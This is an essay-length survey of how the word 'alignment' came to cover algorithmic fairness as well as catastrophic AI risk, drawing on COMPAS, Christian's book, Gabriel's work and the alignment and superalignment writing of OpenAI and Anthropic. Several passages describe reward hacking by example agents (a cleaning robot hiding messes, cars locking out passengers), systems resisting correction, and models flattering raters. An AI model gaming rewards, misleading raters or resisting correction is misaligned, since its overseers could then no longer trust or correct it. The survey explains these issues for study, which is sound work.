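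Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be best to let the positive predictive value (PPV) differ between groups. One way to do this is to set a separate cutoff for each group, but then two defendants with identical scores could receive different labels because of their race. Many people would call this unfair, while others would call it the only way to stop innocent people in one group from being mislabeled more often. The shared-structure argument assumes that there is something people want that the objective fails to capture. Here the people concerned want different things, and it is mathematically impossible for the system to satisfy them all.

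Better prediction would help only partly. If the PPV rose to 0.9 and the FNR fell to 0.1 in both groups, the false positive rates would drop to 0.10 and about 0.04. Far fewer people would suffer from mistakes, but one group's rate would still be more than twice the other's. Only perfect prediction would remove the conflict, and nobody can predict crime perfectly.

COMPAS also has a proxy problem, because recorded offences stand in for actual ones. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often, the recorded base rates are misleading, and so is any score trained on them. Better data could correct this, just as better data on illness improved the health algorithm. But the conflict between definitions of fairness would remain as long as the true base rates differed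 at all.

The fairness of a score also depends on how an institution uses it. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help rather than who gets a harsher penalty. Then a false positive may give someone help they did not need, and a false negative may deprive someone of support. The same scores can therefore benefit a group that they would harm in a sentencing hearing, so inspecting the software alone cannot show whether it treats people fairly.

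### Incompetence, intention and resistance

Jha and colleagues distinguish harms that AI systems cause through competence from harms they cause through incompetence. A takeover requires a very competent system, but bias can arise when a system learns a crude association from unrepresentative data, or when its developers give it a task that nobody knows how to do. The difficulty Google's software had with dark-skinned faces is an example of incompetence. More capable software would have done less harm, whereas a paperclip maximiser becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

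Bias can also arise when software does exactly what an institution intends. If a landlord wants to exclude tenants of one race and the rental software does so, the software has been specified correctly. The remedy is to stop the landlord, because matching the software more closely to the landlord's wishes would only make the discrimination more efficient.

Systems also differ in how they respond to correction. The health algorithm had no way to interfere when its manufacturer changed what it predicted. In the usual argument about catastrophic risk, a capable system has a reason to prevent such a change. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, try to define this difference mathematically. They call a learning system "strategic" if it changes the world while optimising its objective, and "agnostic" if any change comes afterwards,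 as a side effect of using what it has learned.

They prove that systems that only learn from data are not strategic. Such a system receives examples from a fixed source, and nothing it does during training can alter the examples that come next. The health algorithm could not raise its accuracy by making patients' care cheaper. Reinforcement learning in the real world is different, because the system's actions affect what happens next and therefore its reward. In one of their examples, developers reward self-driving cars for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping to the legal speed, but leave passengers out of the reward. The cars stop until the confused passengers get out, then lock their doors and drive perfectly while empty.

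Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that without this distinction, a definition of misalignment would be useless because it would include every technology with an unforeseen effect. Cattle farming contributes to climate change, for example, but that is not an alignment problem between farmers and cows. This objection is fair against the broadest form of the shared-structure argument. But they go too far in describing agnostic systems as safe. The health algorithm was agnostic, and so safe in the sense that it would not scheme to preserve its errors, but it still passed over very sick people.

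Some simple systems are hard to place on one side of the line. Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that an algorithm that maximises clicks on social media can get more of them by changing its users than by studying them, because people with more extreme political views are more predictable. He blames such software for helping to revive fascism, which is a large claim. But if he is right about the mechanism, an algorithm with no understanding of people can act strategically in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' sense. Chatbots may also come closer to the line. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned in particular about developers who train a system on data, release it, and then train it further through reinforcement learning on its users.

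Jha and colleagues reject any single concept of alignment because progress in one sense can mean regress in another. That conclusion does not follow, since a drug may help a patient's heart and damage their kidneys, and both effects still matter to the patient's health. The differences between algorithmic bias and AI takeover are better evidence that the two problems need different remedies than that they need different names.

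### The same question for powerful systems

Defenders of the shared-structure argument have a good reply to the COMPAS case. People disagree about the target outside courts and hospitals too, because the question "whose values?" arises for any system powerful enough to affect many people. Russell devotes a chapter of *Human Compatible* to the complications that human beings introduce, including how a machine should trade one person's preferences against another's. In *Value Alignment*, a lecture for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, Hu (2026) includes a definition of an aligned AI agent as one that does what is morally right, then observes that moral philosophers disagree about what that is.

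Learning morality from examples doesn't avoid the difficulty, since somebody has to choose the examples. Hu warns that the behaviour of a majority may override the values of a minority. Preference training shows how this could happen. If 70 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the usual formula gives A a score about 0.85 higher. A language model trained only to maximise that score will give answer A every time, and the other 30 percent of raters never get the answer they prefer. A more accurate reward model would produce the same result, because this one already predicts the raters' choices correctly.

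The reply succeeds, but it shows a different similarity between the two concerns from the one the original argument proposed. Both raise a political question about whose wishes count, as well as a technical one about how to state them. They differ in how much of the difficulty is political. Almost nobody wants a machine to take over the world, so people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree to rule that out, and the hard part is building a system that complies. Northpointe could change the COMPAS score, or a court could stop using it, so the main difficulty there is agreeing on what would be fair.

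If engineers did learn to control very capable systems, they would face more disputes like the one over COMPAS. Hu gives the example of personal agents that buy concert tickets. Even if each agent does exactly what its user wants, prices may spike when everyone has one, and people with better agents may get most of the seats. Somebody would still have to decide who should get the tickets.

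## How did research papers and popular books bring fairness under the word?

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), an early research agenda, has no heading for discrimination by software. It divides the work into short-term and long-term priorities, and nearly 7,000 people signed an open letter supporting them. Race and gender come up only in the short-term list, under labour market forecasting, where the concern is that automation may widen the gap between rich and poor and that the resulting disparity may fall along lines of race, class and gender. That concern is about who loses income when machines take over jobs, which is different from software rejecting women's job applications. The short-term section on law and ethics, which covers topics from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons and privacy, doesn't mention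 such discrimination either.

Alignment comes up in the long-term list. Russell and colleagues expected that people would one day want machines to act powerfully in many areas of life, and that it would be hard to align the machines' values with our own because nobody could write down everything such machines should care about. They gave the example of law, which programmers in 2015 could not turn into a utility function as a whole. Even if they could have, the result would have been unsatisfactory, because legislators assume that people with ordinary human values will interpret the law flexibly.

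Even so, the agenda could have covered biased software. Russell and colleagues separated verification (did the engineers build the system right?) from validity (did they build the right system?). A robot vacuum told to clean up as much dirt as possible may empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. It meets its specification, but the specification should have been to keep the floor clean. The hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness was invalid in the same way. Validity appears in both lists, so discrimination could have been included in either.

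Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came closer to including fairness but deliberately set it aside. Their subject was accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that designers do not intend and that results from poor design. In the introduction they name fairness among the concerns that AI has raised and strongly support work on it, but say they will discuss "another class of problem". Fairness returns near the end as one of six topics under "Related Problems in Safety", where they ask how to make sure that machine learning systems don't discriminate. They expected these topics to overlap fruitfully with their own.

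The same section has an entry for the "Futurist Community", which includes MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios about superintelligence could make discussion needlessly speculative, and they preferred to study failures of existing techniques. They treated both fairness and superintelligence as subjects close to their own.

Some of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) are hard to separate from fairness. The paper illustrates them with a robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or hide a mess under something it can't see through to earn its reward for a tidy room. If it learned its job in factories, it might use cleaning materials too harsh for an office. Researchers call this problem distributional shift, because the system meets data unlike the data it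 learned from. To study it, Amodei and colleagues proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and testing it on noisy and accented speech. Existing recognisers did badly on such tests and were usually overconfident about their mistakes. A speaker with an accent might reasonably call this discrimination. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the 2016 definitions with real cases and looked for difficulties that the original framework did not address.

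### Three popular books

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) warned the public about different dangers in different words. Bostrom wrote about the "control problem" of keeping control of a machine far more intelligent than people in virtually every field. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) identifies the cornerstone of his argument as the thesis that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. If that is right, a machine will not become kinder as it becomes more intelligent, and it could cause a catastrophe without anyone meaning harm. O'Neil, a mathematician, wrote about models that score people for things like jobs and loans. She called a model a weapon of math destruction if it was opaque, widely used and damaging.

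Bostrom and O'Neil also differ on who has control. In Bostrom's story, the people who built the machine lose control of it and suffer along with everyone else. O'Neil describes institutions that control the models they use to score people, who have no control themselves. Making machines obey their owners would solve much of Bostrom's problem but could make O'Neil's worse.

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) described a failure of value alignment in terms that could cover both algorithmic fairness and catastrophic risk. In the description, which Gabriel and Ghazavi quote, people, perhaps inadvertently, "imbue machines with objectives that are imperfectly aligned with our own". This doesn't require a superintelligent machine, and the book also discusses a photo label and social media. But the book is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and its main subject is how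 people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

### Brian Christian's hunch

Christian (2020) went further in *The Alignment Problem*, giving fairness a large place in a book named for alignment. Christian is an American writer who studied computer science and philosophy. He had some ties to the field, as he had been a visiting scholar at Berkeley since 2012, and CHAI's *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show* lists him as an affiliate of the centre, which Russell founded. Polhemus (2020), in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, quotes him as saying that the book was rooted in four years of research.

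In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Christian said that Bostrom and O'Neil had each pulled a fire alarm, Bostrom for long-term risk and O'Neil for the ethics of machine learning. He wanted his book to be about the people who responded. When he began working on the book full-time in 2016, the two communities seemed to him to be colliding. *Concrete Problems* and ProPublica's report on COMPAS came out around the same time that summer.

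He suspected that technical AI safety and the study of fairness, accountability and transparency "were really part of the same project". Both were about getting machine learning systems to do what people want, whether the system was a parole classifier with six parameters or a language model with 100 billion. He found the idea "pretty polarising" when he tried it on people in the field. About half agreed and half disagreed.

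Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems* and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, was among those who agreed. According to Christian, Amodei replied that people underappreciated how closely related the problems were, even at a technical level. His reply fits the paper, which set fairness aside but predicted a useful overlap. By 2021 Christian thought his own view had held up, and that more people had moved toward it than away from it.

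"About half" is Christian's recollection from a few years later, and he doesn't say how many people he asked or which field the doubters came from. It is still useful evidence, because he favoured the idea and had little reason to exaggerate the opposition. His website's description of the book covers systems that fail to do what we want or expect, creating ethical and potentially existential risks, and continues, "Researchers call this the alignment problem." But many of the researchers he met in 2016 would not have used one name for all of it.

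### From word lists to the off switch

The book has three parts, "Prophecy", "Agency" and "Normativity". The first is about systems that make predictions. Its cases include the Google Photos label, facial recognition that works badly for minorities, COMPAS, and gender bias in software that learns the meanings of words from large amounts of text. Such software represents each word as a list of numbers, so researchers can do arithmetic with words. If they subtract "man" from "doctor" and add "woman", the word nearest to the result may be "nurse".

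Christian describes how to remove the gender component from the numbers that represent each word. A review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor (2021) notes that the results are messy. The corrected system treated "grandmothered in" as just as appropriate as "grandfathered in". Whether "rabbi" should have a gender depends on whether the speaker means an Orthodox or a Reform congregation. To remove stereotypes, someone therefore has to decide which associations are stereotypes, and they can't determine this from the text that the software learned from.

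Another case in the first part is harder to assign to either fairness or safety, because it involves neither prejudice nor a machine that resists correction. Researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could recover at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were low-risk. The pattern was real, but it existed because doctors considered asthma so dangerous that they sent these patients straight to hospital and often to intensive care. Anyone who acted on the model's predictions would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, realised that a neural network he had trained on the same data must have learned the same rule, hidden from view. The case supports Christian's hunch quite well, because the model was accurate about the wrong thing, like the software that predicted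 patients' costs.

The second part is about reinforcement learning. In an example Christian also gave Wiblin and Harris, Danish researchers in the 1990s gave a simulated cyclist points for moving towards a destination. They didn't subtract points when it moved away, so it learned to ride in circles as fast as possible. The third part covers machines that learn what people want by watching or asking them, and how to keep a capable machine correctable.

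This order makes the argument easier to accept. Readers first meet the alignment problem in courts and hospitals, where the harm is familiar, and then see the same term applied to machines that might resist being switched off. But the order can't show that the same methods will work for all of these problems. Penalizing the cyclist for riding backwards would fix that reward, whereas no change to the COMPAS score would satisfy everybody's idea of fairness.

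### How each community read the book

The book won praise from both sides. Christian's website quotes O'Neil, Russell and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. O'Neil praises the book's survey of the "AI fairness" community and the limitations of its ideas. Quotations on an author's website are always favourable, so full reviews are better evidence of what readers took from the book.

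Two reviewers saw the cases of bias in Christian's book as leading up to something bigger. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor was sceptical at first, because most writers who concentrate on existing AI miss the scale of the catastrophe that smarter machines could cause. Christian won this reviewer over by arranging present-day failures so that people would wonder whether they were signs of a larger problem. *Book Review*, on the AI Alignment Forum, calls the book fantastic, although its reviewer had "an ax to grind" and searched for errors. It takes the fairness chapters seriously and works through the conflict between accurate predictions and equal treatment, but it identifies "the heart of the alignment problem" as corrigibility, which Christian reaches only towards the end.

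Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who works on responsible AI, read the book very differently. Her review for Nature, *AI — the people and places that make, use and manage it* (Dignum, 2021), also covered Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, a book about the minerals, labour and data that AI consumes. She thought the two books together drew attention to excessive reliance on statistical prediction, automated decisions and the concentration of power in large companies. She praised both, but concluded that education and social change, not technological fixes, would address the source of bias. Her review doesn't mention superintelligence. She and the safety-minded reviewers admired the same book but disagreed about which of its problems was central, so its good reception is weak evidence that either community had adopted the other's concerns.

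There is also no good evidence that Christian's book caused the change in usage. *Desired behaviors*, an article on alignment as a new principle in AI ethics, gives the book's title as an example of how common the word had become by 2020. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* describes social bias as a form of the more general alignment problem and cites Christian as one of five sources. So some researchers found the book a convenient authority for the broad sense, but they might have used the word that way without it, since the same claim had appeared in a research paper two years earlier.

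### Fairness and incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) states that problems of fairness and bias "are fundamentally alignment problems". One of its examples is software that should distinguish between job applicants by ability but not by gender or race. The same paragraph covers the accidents from *Concrete Problems* and the difficulty of building machines that accept being switched off. Amodei and colleagues had listed fairness as a related problem, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treated it as part of the same problem.

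The argument comes from the economics of contracts. An ideal contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation, but real contracts never do. Suppose a farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract doesn't mention a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten, but both parties would expect these events to make a difference. Courts, laws and customs supply the missing terms.

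Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to such a contract. Its designers can't foresee every situation, adding detail takes time and money, and nobody knows how to measure some of the things that matter. They conclude that a misspecified reward is routine and largely unavoidable, "not an accident". They therefore argue that engineers should plan for it and try to build machines that can fill gaps from law and culture as people do. A human recruiter who hears "find me the best candidates" understands that the law against racial discrimination still applies, but hiring software has only its objective and its data to work from.

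They also explain why alignment with a whole society is harder than alignment with one person. In theory, a perfectly competitive market is a form of alignment, because it produces an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. But it gives more weight to people who start with more money. If one patient can pay $1,000 for a nurse's visit and a sicker patient can pay only $100, the nurse goes to the first patient. Economists have also shown that individual preferences alone don't add up to a coherent measure of social welfare, so somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thereby bring fairness under the word alignment, while accepting that the result of that judgement will inevitably be misaligned with some people's values.

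### Whose values, and who chooses them?

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, made that collective judgement the centre of the subject. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the problem into a technical part, how to give a machine values, and a normative part, which values to give it. Gabriel doubts that engineers can finish the technical part first and add whatever values people choose afterwards. Reinforcement learning builds agents that maximise a total, which suits moral theories that also aim to maximise a total. Suppose an agent can give five people a benefit of 3 each by violating the rights of a sixth, who loses 10. The total rises by 5, so the agent goes ahead. Someone who believes in rights would say that the total is irrelevant. Engineers who choose this method may therefore have taken a side in moral philosophy.

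Gabriel then distinguishes six things that an AI system could be aligned with. To see how they differ, suppose a manager tells an AI assistant to shortlist applicants who resemble the firm's best past employees, most of whom were men.

| Aligned with | What the assistant does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Ranks applicants by resemblance | Men resemble past employees more closely |
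| Expressed intentions | Looks for people the manager means to hire | The manager may mean to exclude women |
| Revealed preferences | Infers what the manager wants from earlier choices | It learns any prejudice in those choices |
| Informed preferences | Does what the manager would want if rational and well informed | A rational, well-informed person can still be prejudiced |
| Interests | Does what is objectively best for the manager | Applicants have interests too |
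| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Someone has to choose the definition |

Even people who suffer from discrimination may not express preferences that would correct it. Gabriel points out that people who have had few opportunities often learn to want less, so a machine that learns from their preferences may keep them at a disadvantage. He favours aligning AI with moral principles, which can combine respect for what users want with limits on what they may do to others.

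People disagree about moral principles, however. Gabriel argues that the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles that people with different beliefs can endorse, and that this doesn't require discovering the true moral theory first. "Fair" here describes how people choose the principles, whereas the algorithmic fairness dispute over COMPAS was about how a score's errors fall on different groups, so a fair vote could still produce a score that treats one group worse.

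Gabriel and Ghazavi connected the two meanings a year later, in a chapter subtitled *from Fairer Algorithms to AI Safety*. They discuss biased parole recommendations, facial analysis and healthcare software, and call these systems examples of "social value misalignment" because they conflict with fairness and with what society wants from them. They criticise alignment research for concentrating on one person and one machine, and argue that a system that affects many people should follow principles those people widely endorse.

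Wide endorsement can't be enough by itself, as one of Gabriel and Ghazavi's own examples shows. The Moral Machine experiment asked millions of people how self-driving cars should choose between victims in a crash. In poorer countries, people tended to give more weight to the lives of those with higher status. Gabriel and Ghazavi think this view is hard to justify however many people hold it.

### Alignment with an adjective

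By 2026 academic authors used "alignment" for both fairness and catastrophic risk, often without saying which they meant. Jha and colleagues find that academics and companies gave the phrase "AI alignment" wider meanings from about 2018. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, defines the problem as ensuring that AI systems "behave in ways that humans prefer". This definition can cover both a prejudiced hiring system and an agent that escapes control, depending on which humans' preferences count.

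Some researchers who study present harms have resisted the broad sense of "alignment". Before the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023, ADM+S, an Australian research centre for automated decision-making, published a critique that contrasted bias, misuse and labour exploitation with the "speculative lens" of AI alignment. Its objection depends on the older, narrower meaning, in which alignment research is mostly about hypothetical future systems.

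Other critics have kept the word but added an adjective. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, proposed "thick alignment" in a lecture at Oxford. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* reports her view that the alignment approach within AI safety is "much too narrow". She borrowed the adjective from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who contrasted thin descriptions of what people do with thick descriptions of what it means to them. Thick alignment adds to the technical work of encoding values in a machine, or thin alignment, the study of how people use the machine, who has power over whom, and what incentives they have. For a parole score, thin alignment might mean adjusting the error rates, while thick alignment would include finding out why the court wants a score and giving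 prisoners and their families a say in whether it should have one.

Sociotechnical alignment similarly broadens what people are trying to align. *New Perspectives on AI Alignment* describes AI as a network of people and technology and "not a bounded entity", so changing the software alone may not fix the problem. Pluralistic alignment instead broadens the standard, requiring a system to serve people with conflicting values rather than an average person. Decolonial alignment lets communities tune a model to their own norms, and collective alignment gives the public a say in choosing the norms. Socioaffective alignment concerns the emotional relationships people form with AI. Bidirectional alignment adds that people must also adapt to AI, for instance by learning when to distrust it.

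Jha and colleagues classify thick, socioaffective and decolonial alignment as kinds of social judiciousness, their name for avoiding harm to society. They think collective and bidirectional alignment may not belong there, because both describe something to achieve rather than a harm to avoid. They recommend using qualified terms like these so that a critic can reject one aim without dismissing all the research called alignment. Qualifiers only partly solve the problem, because two people who both want pluralistic alignment can still disagree about which values a system should refuse to serve.

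## What do AI companies mean by alignment?

A company that sells a chatbot has to decide which values the chatbot should serve, because the chatbot has to respond somehow to every request. Since 2021, AI companies have used "alignment" for their own decisions about this. The word had previously named a research problem about machines that nobody could yet build. With preference training, it also came to mean a quality of existing products that companies could measure, improve and advertise.

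### Helpful, honest and harmless

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, proposed a definition that OpenAI soon borrowed. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task and asks for any details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information, and when it claims to be 80 percent confident, it is right 80 percent of the time. A harmless one refuses to help build a bomb, and it isn't "offensive or discriminatory, either directly or through subtext or bias". The definition therefore included fairness from the start, but only as one part of harmlessness.

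Askell and colleagues wanted to work on alignment directly, which large language models had made possible. Earlier researchers had good reason to study theory or very specialised systems, since they had no capable general-purpose AI to experiment on. Some people thought alignment distracted from the harms of existing AI, and Askell and colleagues answered that a helpful, honest and harmless model would do much to reduce those harms. Some of the researchers most worried about extremely capable AI expected it to pose a qualitatively different problem. Askell and colleagues shared that worry but thought it best to align current models first. They thought that if they and others kept failing at this, it would be a persuasive argument for caution about building more capable models.

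An appendix to Askell and colleagues' paper gives a more general definition, in which alignment is the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same way. Suppose someone planning an attack would most like detailed instructions for a bomb, then vague ones, then a refusal. Their neighbours would rank the three in the opposite order, so no assistant could match both rankings. Askell and colleagues concluded that a single AI very probably can't be maximally aligned with two different people at once, because any two people want some conflicting things. They didn't settle whether users, developers or humanity should come first, but they wrote that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how alignment is defined. For a commercial chatbot, that is usually the company.

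They also considered a fourth quality, "handleable", for an assistant that always responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people meant them. This is close to corrigibility, which a machine may lack even if it has a shutdown button. They called "handleable" a good candidate but noted that a system without this quality would already be less helpful and more harmful. Other people adopted the definition with only the first three qualities. Its detailed explanation mentions discrimination, but readers have to infer that it also covers resistance to correction.

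Askell and colleagues gave language models a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The prompt made the models more accurate at choosing the better of two answers in tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and larger models gained more. The models often avoided harmful behaviour, even though none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have significant limits, because a model might sound like an honest assistant while falsely implying, for example, that it could book a flight.

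They also showed people two answers at a time and asked them to pick the more helpful and honest one. The test compared different models and collected training data at the same time, and a company can run it on any AI product it sells.

### What InstructGPT improved

OpenAI built its training around such comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took the user's intention as their main standard for InstructGPT and used Anthropic's three words as a practical guide. They counted what a user asks for as an explicit intention, and truthfulness and not being "biased, toxic, or otherwise harmful" as implicit ones. This conveniently brings fairness under intent, but it assumes that every user wants an unbiased answer, including someone who asks for a racist joke.

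About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its existing language model. They then ranked the new model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers trying out OpenAI's models on its website. The contractors also marked whether each answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant and whether it denigrated a protected class. At first they marked whether it was potentially harmful too, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because, unlike the faults still on the form, potential harm couldn't be seen in the text, and the contractors had to guess how somebody would use it.

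The training worked very well by the main measure, raters' preferences. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time over those of an equally large GPT-3, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

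The results for toxic language were more mixed. Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue short passages, some of them offensive, and had people and an automatic tool rate the output. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. With an instruction to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. All three results make sense for a model that has learned to follow instructions, and they show that a model aligned with its user can still harm other people. Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually did what users asked even if that could cause harm.

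Bias didn't clearly improve at all. To measure it, Ouyang and colleagues used pairs of sentences that might reveal a stereotype, such as a pair that differs only in whether a nurse is "he" or "she". They calculated how likely the model was to produce each sentence and then the entropy of the two probabilities, p and 1 − p:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A model with no preference gives each of the two sentences a probability of 0.5 and scores 1 bit, the maximum. A model that makes the nurse a woman 80 percent of the time scores about 0.72, and so does one that makes the nurse a man 80 percent of the time, so the measure doesn't distinguish a stereotype from its opposite. By this measure InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3, and it scored worse when instructed to be respectful. Ouyang and colleagues thought that the instructed models might just be more certain of their choices.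 The results therefore show no measured improvement, which is weaker than evidence that the training made the model more prejudiced.

Anthropic reported a similar result a month later. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that gender bias after preference training correlated very strongly with the bias of the underlying language model. The researchers worried that their techniques might make models aligned only "on the surface", with harmful biases that could appear in subtler contexts.

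One likely reason is that raters compare answers to the same prompt, not answers to different prompts. They can see an insult, but algorithmic fairness is mostly about differences between groups, which show up only across many answers. If a chatbot writes slightly warmer references for men than for women, each reference may look fine on its own. A rater who never sees the two sets side by side can't mark down the difference, so the reward model doesn't learn to penalize it.

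### Whose preferences?

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group of people, and not with "any broader notion of 'human values'". Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, but their disagreements seldom appeared in the data because OpenAI usually had just one of them judge each comparison to save money. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a text particularly affects a minority group, the judgments of raters from that group should perhaps be given more weight.

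The researchers' preferences also shaped the model, because they wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions. The preferences of OpenAI's customers did too, because the model was trained on their prompts. Ouyang and colleagues observed that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what those people want. A chatbot aligned with that customer could have the same fault as a recommender that maximises clicks.

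The extra training that produced the largest InstructGPT took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second), plus the contractors' time. That was less than 2 percent of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to train GPT-3. By the raters' judgements, such training improved a model's helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was a better use of money than training bigger ones.

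The press reported InstructGPT as progress on the original problem. *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022), published in Fortune, defined the term as the difficulty of making an AI system do what humans want. That is a fair summary of what InstructGPT did, but people had also described the problem of controlling superhuman machines this way, and InstructGPT was at most a first step toward solving that.

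### From alignment to "superalignment"

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) distinguishes aligning the company's commercial models from aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The aim of the research is to align AGI. The post lists "truthfulness, fairness, and safety" among the implicit intentions that InstructGPT learns to follow. But OpenAI also wrote that aligning its commercial models was much easier than aligning AGI, since the commercial models weren't smarter than people and most of their tasks were easy to check.

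Preference training depends on raters being able to check a model's output easily. If they can't find the flaws in a long computer program, a model may learn to tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI planned to train AI systems to help with the checking, and reported that people found 50 percent more flaws in a model's summaries when the model wrote critical comments on them. It hoped that later systems could do most alignment research. It said the question of whom the systems should be aligned with was important but outside the scope of the post.

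After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users shared answers that they found politically biased or offensive. OpenAI responded in February with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), which describes better methods for "aligning AI systems with human values" as a top priority. The post is mainly about how a chatbot should talk to users, what opinions it should express and when it should refuse a request. OpenAI told its reviewers not to favour any political group and said that any bias that still emerged was a bug. It also planned to let users customise ChatGPT, even to produce things that others would strongly disagree with, and to give the public some say over the limits.

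Alignment here had become broad enough to include dealing with a biased chatbot, but OpenAI still treated fairness as a separate research field. The same post invites applications from researchers in "fairness and representation, alignment, and sociotechnical research".

Anthropic also used the word in more than one sense. *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) describes the "technical alignment problem" as one of systems more competent than human experts whose goals conflict with people's interests. It compares people overseeing such systems to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Yet it also lists "debiasing", along with preference training, under "alignment capabilities", its name for methods that make AI more helpful, honest and harmless. A separate category, "alignment science", covers research into whether these methods really work and whether they would work on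 stronger systems.

In July 2023 OpenAI gave the original problem a new name, superalignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) asks how people can ensure that AI systems "much smarter than humans follow human intent". Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead a team with a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. They gave themselves four years to solve the problem. They planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align stronger systems. They would test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected them.

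OpenAI left bias and discrimination out of "superalignment" and assigned them to other work, along with misuse, disinformation and the safety of ChatGPT. This restored the restriction in MIRI's 2014 agenda, which used "aligned" only for machines smarter than people. OpenAI needed the prefix "super" because it already used "alignment" for its work on chatbots.

| Document | What "aligned" requires | Where bias belongs |
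|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues, December 2021 | Being helpful, honest and harmless | Under harm |
| Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | Acting on the user's intention | Under implicit intention |
| OpenAI, August 2022 | Following human values and intent | Under implicit intention, as fairness |
| OpenAI, February 2023 | Matching human values | At the centre of the post, with fairness research listed separately |
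| Anthropic, March 2023 | Having goals compatible with people's interests | Under methods of alignment |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Following human intent while much smarter than people | In other work |

The word "superalignment" has since been used more broadly. IBM's *What is superalignment?*, an explainer for a general audience, lists "bias and discrimination" next to loss of control among the risks of advanced AI without superalignment. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever, Leike and other safety researchers had left, according to a different, unsigned explainer with the same title.

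### Is it alignment or product development?

Jessica Dai, a doctoral student at Berkeley, argued in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (The Gradient, 2023) that much of the companies' alignment work was "product development in disguise". She thought preference training was almost perfectly suited to making a product that people will pay for, and compared it to the focus groups that marketers have long used. She objected that a company's need for revenue shapes which problems it solves, whatever its staff believe, but she didn't think the researchers were insincere or that they should stop.

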